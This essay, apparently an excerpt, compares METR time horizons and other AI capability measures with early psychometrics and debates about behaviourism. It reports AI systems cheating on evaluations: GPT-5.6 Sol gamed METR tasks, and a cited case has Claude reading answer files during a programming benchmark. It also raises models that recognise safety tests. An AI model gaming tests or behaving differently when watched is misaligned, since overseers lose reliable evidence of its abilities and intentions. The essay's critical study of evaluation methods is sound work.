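| Objection | METR's horizon | Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | OpenAI's success rates |
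|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a power explains nothing | Applies if someone cites the horizon as a cause | Applies to the total, less to some of the parts | Does not apply |
| Tests record acquired skill | Applies, and limits what the horizon shows about other work | Applies to most of the abilities | True but harmless |
| The measure defines the thing measured | Applies, as METR largely accepts | Applies to the total | Applies to what counts as success |
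| A score supports only predictions | METR mostly claims no more | The definition claims more | OpenAI claims less |

### Citing a horizon as a cause

A model's time horizon is a point on a curve that METR fitted to the model's successes and failures. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms it is an intervening variable, and METR uses it as one. Saying that a model finished a task because it has a 17-hour horizon explains no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) shows how easy this mistake is to make. It argues that evaluators should measure traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. It requires only that such traits show up as statistical regularities in behaviour, but it also refers to "latent dispositions that generate those outcomes". If sycophancy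 is just the regularity, it can't also produce the agreeable answers, so something else inside the model must produce them.

Hendrycks and colleagues' total score is open to the same objection. They compare general intelligence to the horsepower of an engine limited by its weakest parts, a comparison close to Boring's of 1923, but a total score does not produce the performance it summarizes. The entry for long-term memory is different because it corresponds to a known feature of the model. GPT-5's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so nothing it reads can change them. Engineers know this without a memory test, and it explains why the model forgets a colleague's preferences unless someone supplies them again. Researchers have no comparable account of "on-the-spot reasoning".

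### The skills that developers train

Bernard's objection that tests record only acquired skill was aimed at people who thought they were measuring inheritance. Nobody thinks a language model's programming skill is innate, and for OpenAI's purposes it hardly matters where an agent's skill came from. A manager who wants an agent to monitor a training run doesn't need to know how readily the agent would have learned something else.

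The objection matters more to anyone who treats METR's horizon as a measure of general ability. Developers have improved coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts and works best when a computer can check them. A computer could also check success on METR's older tasks, so those tasks sampled the kind of skill that developers find easiest to train, much as the Army's Alpha test asked about words that some recruits had met far more often than others. If part of the rise in horizons came from this training, we would expect the weak results that models get on tasks that need judgement. Those results do not show how large that part is, because judgement might also simply be harder.

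METR had seen signs of this before. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

The objection applies more strongly to some parts of Hendrycks and colleagues' profile than to others. General knowledge is acquired by definition. On-the-spot reasoning is supposed to be the ability to solve problems a system has not practised, but a model may have practised thousands of puzzles of the same type, in which case a high reasoning score would also partly reflect acquired skill.

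### Does the measure define the thing measured?

METR is fairly open about defining its quantity by its procedure, as Boring did with intelligence. When it replaced its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) said the improvement was worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". A "12-hour horizon" means 12 hours of work on these tasks for people with little or no prior knowledge of the project, whom METR compares to a new employee or a freelance contractor.

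Lippmann complained that testers had to guess which puzzles required intelligence. METR also has to choose its tasks, but it measures their difficulty by how long they take people. This avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues found in some statistical models of test scores, which infer a task's difficulty from the AI systems' own failures. Researchers can then check whether human time predicts difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did so with 228 tasks and 26 systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

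The human times behind the curve are uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that METR put at eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is to be expected, because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would halve and the rate of growth would stay the same. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, though it could still change if METR's stronger professionals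 tended to get the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from a theory that psychologists had developed for people long before, so it was not designed to suit machines. But the total is an index, like the cost of living, and depends on how its parts are weighted. They chose to weight the abilities equally, so a system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90 per cent, even though it would start each day with no memory of its job. If storing memories counted double, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52 per cent.

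Evaluators could publish only the profile of scores, without the arbitrary total. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) recommends this on practical grounds, because models can match experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Somebody would still have to decide which tasks go under each heading.

OpenAI counts a task as a success if the agent finishes it without human help, which is sensible for a company that wants to save its researchers' time. But the researchers choose the tasks, so the success rate also depends on what they delegate. Suppose agents always complete 80 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If easy tasks made up 19 per cent of the work in March and 51 per cent in October, overall success would double from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents.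 OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they delegate. People probably hand over harder work as agents improve, in which case the published rise would understate their improvement.

### How far do the predictions reach?

Thorndike wanted testers to claim no more for their scores than what the scores had been shown to predict. METR's time horizon predicts performance reasonably well on tasks like METR's own, but much less well on ordinary work.

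In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a well-known index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index. A top score therefore did not show that a model was good enough for the job, though both models can probably do a good deal of the work, since the standard for an employee is high.

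*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from benchmark results were about 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for work inside Google. These ratios need some care, because the long horizons are extrapolated from Epoch's index rather than measured by METR, and because a self-contained task with full instructions differs from a colleague's partly explained request. But anyone who took "a 17-hour horizon" to mean "does two days of my job" would have been badly wrong, and METR itself warns against that interpretation.

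Predictions can improve if evaluators measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. On most tests, more ability never hurts, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. An agent that never asks for confirmation will eventually delete the wrong files, while one that asks before every step won't finish anything. A recent statistical framework gives a model a high chance of success when its tendency lies within an ideal band. It uses one curve that rises at the bottom of the band and another that falls at the top. Researchers tested the framework on six families of language models after shifting their tendencies in either direction. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone.

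Thorndike would have approved of this result because the prediction about new cases could have failed, and making it didn't require a view about what the tendencies are.

### Test-takers that evaluators can copy

METR has each model attempt every task six times with no memory of earlier attempts, which would be impossible with a child. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time. If it had an even chance at each of these tasks, it would succeed on all six attempts at about one task in 64. In fact it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single attempt at each task would have hidden this pattern. The 50 percent success rate therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks. Something other than length makes some of them easy for GPT-5 and others too hard, and METR's curve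 doesn't show what it is.

Developers can also retrain a model and see what improves, or examine its internal workings, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with models that add. Bernard could not find out which words Ben had met before taking a vocabulary test, but the developer of a language model at least has a record of the training text and could remove part of it, retrain the model and compare the results.

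Testers in the 1920s had an advantage over today's outside evaluators because they knew more about their subjects' schooling. Thorndike limited his prediction about twelve-year-old boys to those with ordinary American opportunities, and he had a fair idea of what those were. Language models have no comparable standard training. One company may have built thousands of practice exercises for software agents while another concentrated on mathematics, and outsiders seldom learn the details. Two models with the same score can therefore differ far more in their training than two pupils from different towns differ in their schooling.

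Cheating also causes more trouble now. METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of the tasks. The horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A schoolteacher who catches a pupil copying faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the copied answer doesn't show whether the pupil could have solved the problem herself. Cheating had already affected other models' results, and METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that its scoring had passed on tasks longer than eight hours.

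### When is a prediction enough?

A research manager deciding whether to let agents monitor training runs needs a success rate, some idea of how much harm the failures do, and reasonable confidence that next month's runs will resemble last month's. She does not need to know whether the agents "understand" training runs. A claim about the agents' underlying capacity becomes useful when conditions change in ways nobody has tested.

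*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) takes a simple example from earlier work on walking robots. Very simple controllers that swing the legs in a fixed rhythm were competitive on the usual benchmarks with controllers that had learned to walk by trial and error. When experimenters added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple ones kept going. The benchmark results did not indicate this difference, but anyone who knew that the simple controllers did not use the sensors could have predicted it without running the experiment.

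Safety claims often concern conditions that nobody wants to test. For example, a developer might argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims, because their abilities are limited or because their training is meant to make them behave well.

One reason to think the risk is low is that the models have limited ability. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, this means they would probably fail to cause a disaster even if they tried. Evaluators can support that claim with behavioural tests, provided the models really do try during them. The other possible reason is that the models would not try. Testing this directly would mean giving a model a real opportunity to cause a disaster, so the evidence has to come from milder situations, where a model that behaves well might be well-meaning or might have recognised a test. Predictions from past scores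 are weakest here, and knowledge of the causal basis would help most.

An argument that depends on what today's models cannot do also goes out of date. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days, they will grow about sevenfold in a year. A horizon doesn't directly measure the power to do harm, but the argument's conclusion still needs checking again fairly soon.

### Behaviourism about AI

Some writers now defend behaviourism itself as the right way to think about language models. They hold that intelligence simply is behaviour finely adapted to an environment, whether that of a rat looking for food or an engineer earning a salary. On this view, training strengthens responses that lead to good results, much as reward does in animals, and a new situation prompts a new combination of learned responses. This would explain how a model can write something that appears nowhere in its training data.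 Defenders add that many different internal structures could produce the same behaviour, so researchers would do better to study a model's training than its internal structure, much as Mendel worked out the laws of heredity without knowing about genes.

The emphasis on training is useful, and it fits the evidence that models improve fastest where developers can reward success automatically. Mendel's work is a poor example for behaviourism, though, because he explained his pea plants by supposing that each one carried paired factors that nobody had seen. Strict behaviourists wanted to avoid exactly this kind of hypothetical construct, and biologists later found the genes. Different structures can produce the same behaviour, but only while conditions stay the same. The walking robots began to behave differently from one another as soon as their sensors became noisy.

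Herbert Roitblat, in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, accepts much of this description of the models but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that they learn associations between contexts and responses. He argues that they are therefore not intelligent, because intelligence is a property of a mind and not of behaviour. He says that inferring intelligence from a passed benchmark commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since an intelligent system would pass, but so might one that had memorised the answers. He cites a report that Claude got part of its score on a programming benchmark by reading the answers in the files it was working on.

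This is logically correct, but it applies equally to a doctor who infers measles from a rash. A passed test can be good evidence without being proof, and if a system has memorised a benchmark, the right response is to write a better one. Roitblat himself thinks nobody can prove that a system is or is not intelligent.

His further claims about what the models lack are harder to accept. He says a model stores only the probability of each token in each context, and has to learn each one independently. GPT-J's method of adding small numbers is a counterexample, since it uses the same rotating patterns for thousands of different sums. He also argues that a model cannot represent whether a statement is true, because a single token such as "purple" is neither true nor false. But a single word in a person's sentence is neither true nor false either. Research on whether language models contain internal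 patterns that track truth is unsettled, but it at least suggests that the question should be settled by experiment.

Roitblat's best argument against the behaviourists comes from Chomsky. Skinner had suggested that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" does so because of past rewards for saying it. Chomsky objected that we know about the rewards only because the person said "Dutch", so the explanation is as empty as any appeal to an instinct. But a language model's developer can look up which answers the training rewarded, change the rewards, train another copy and see whether it still says "Dutch".
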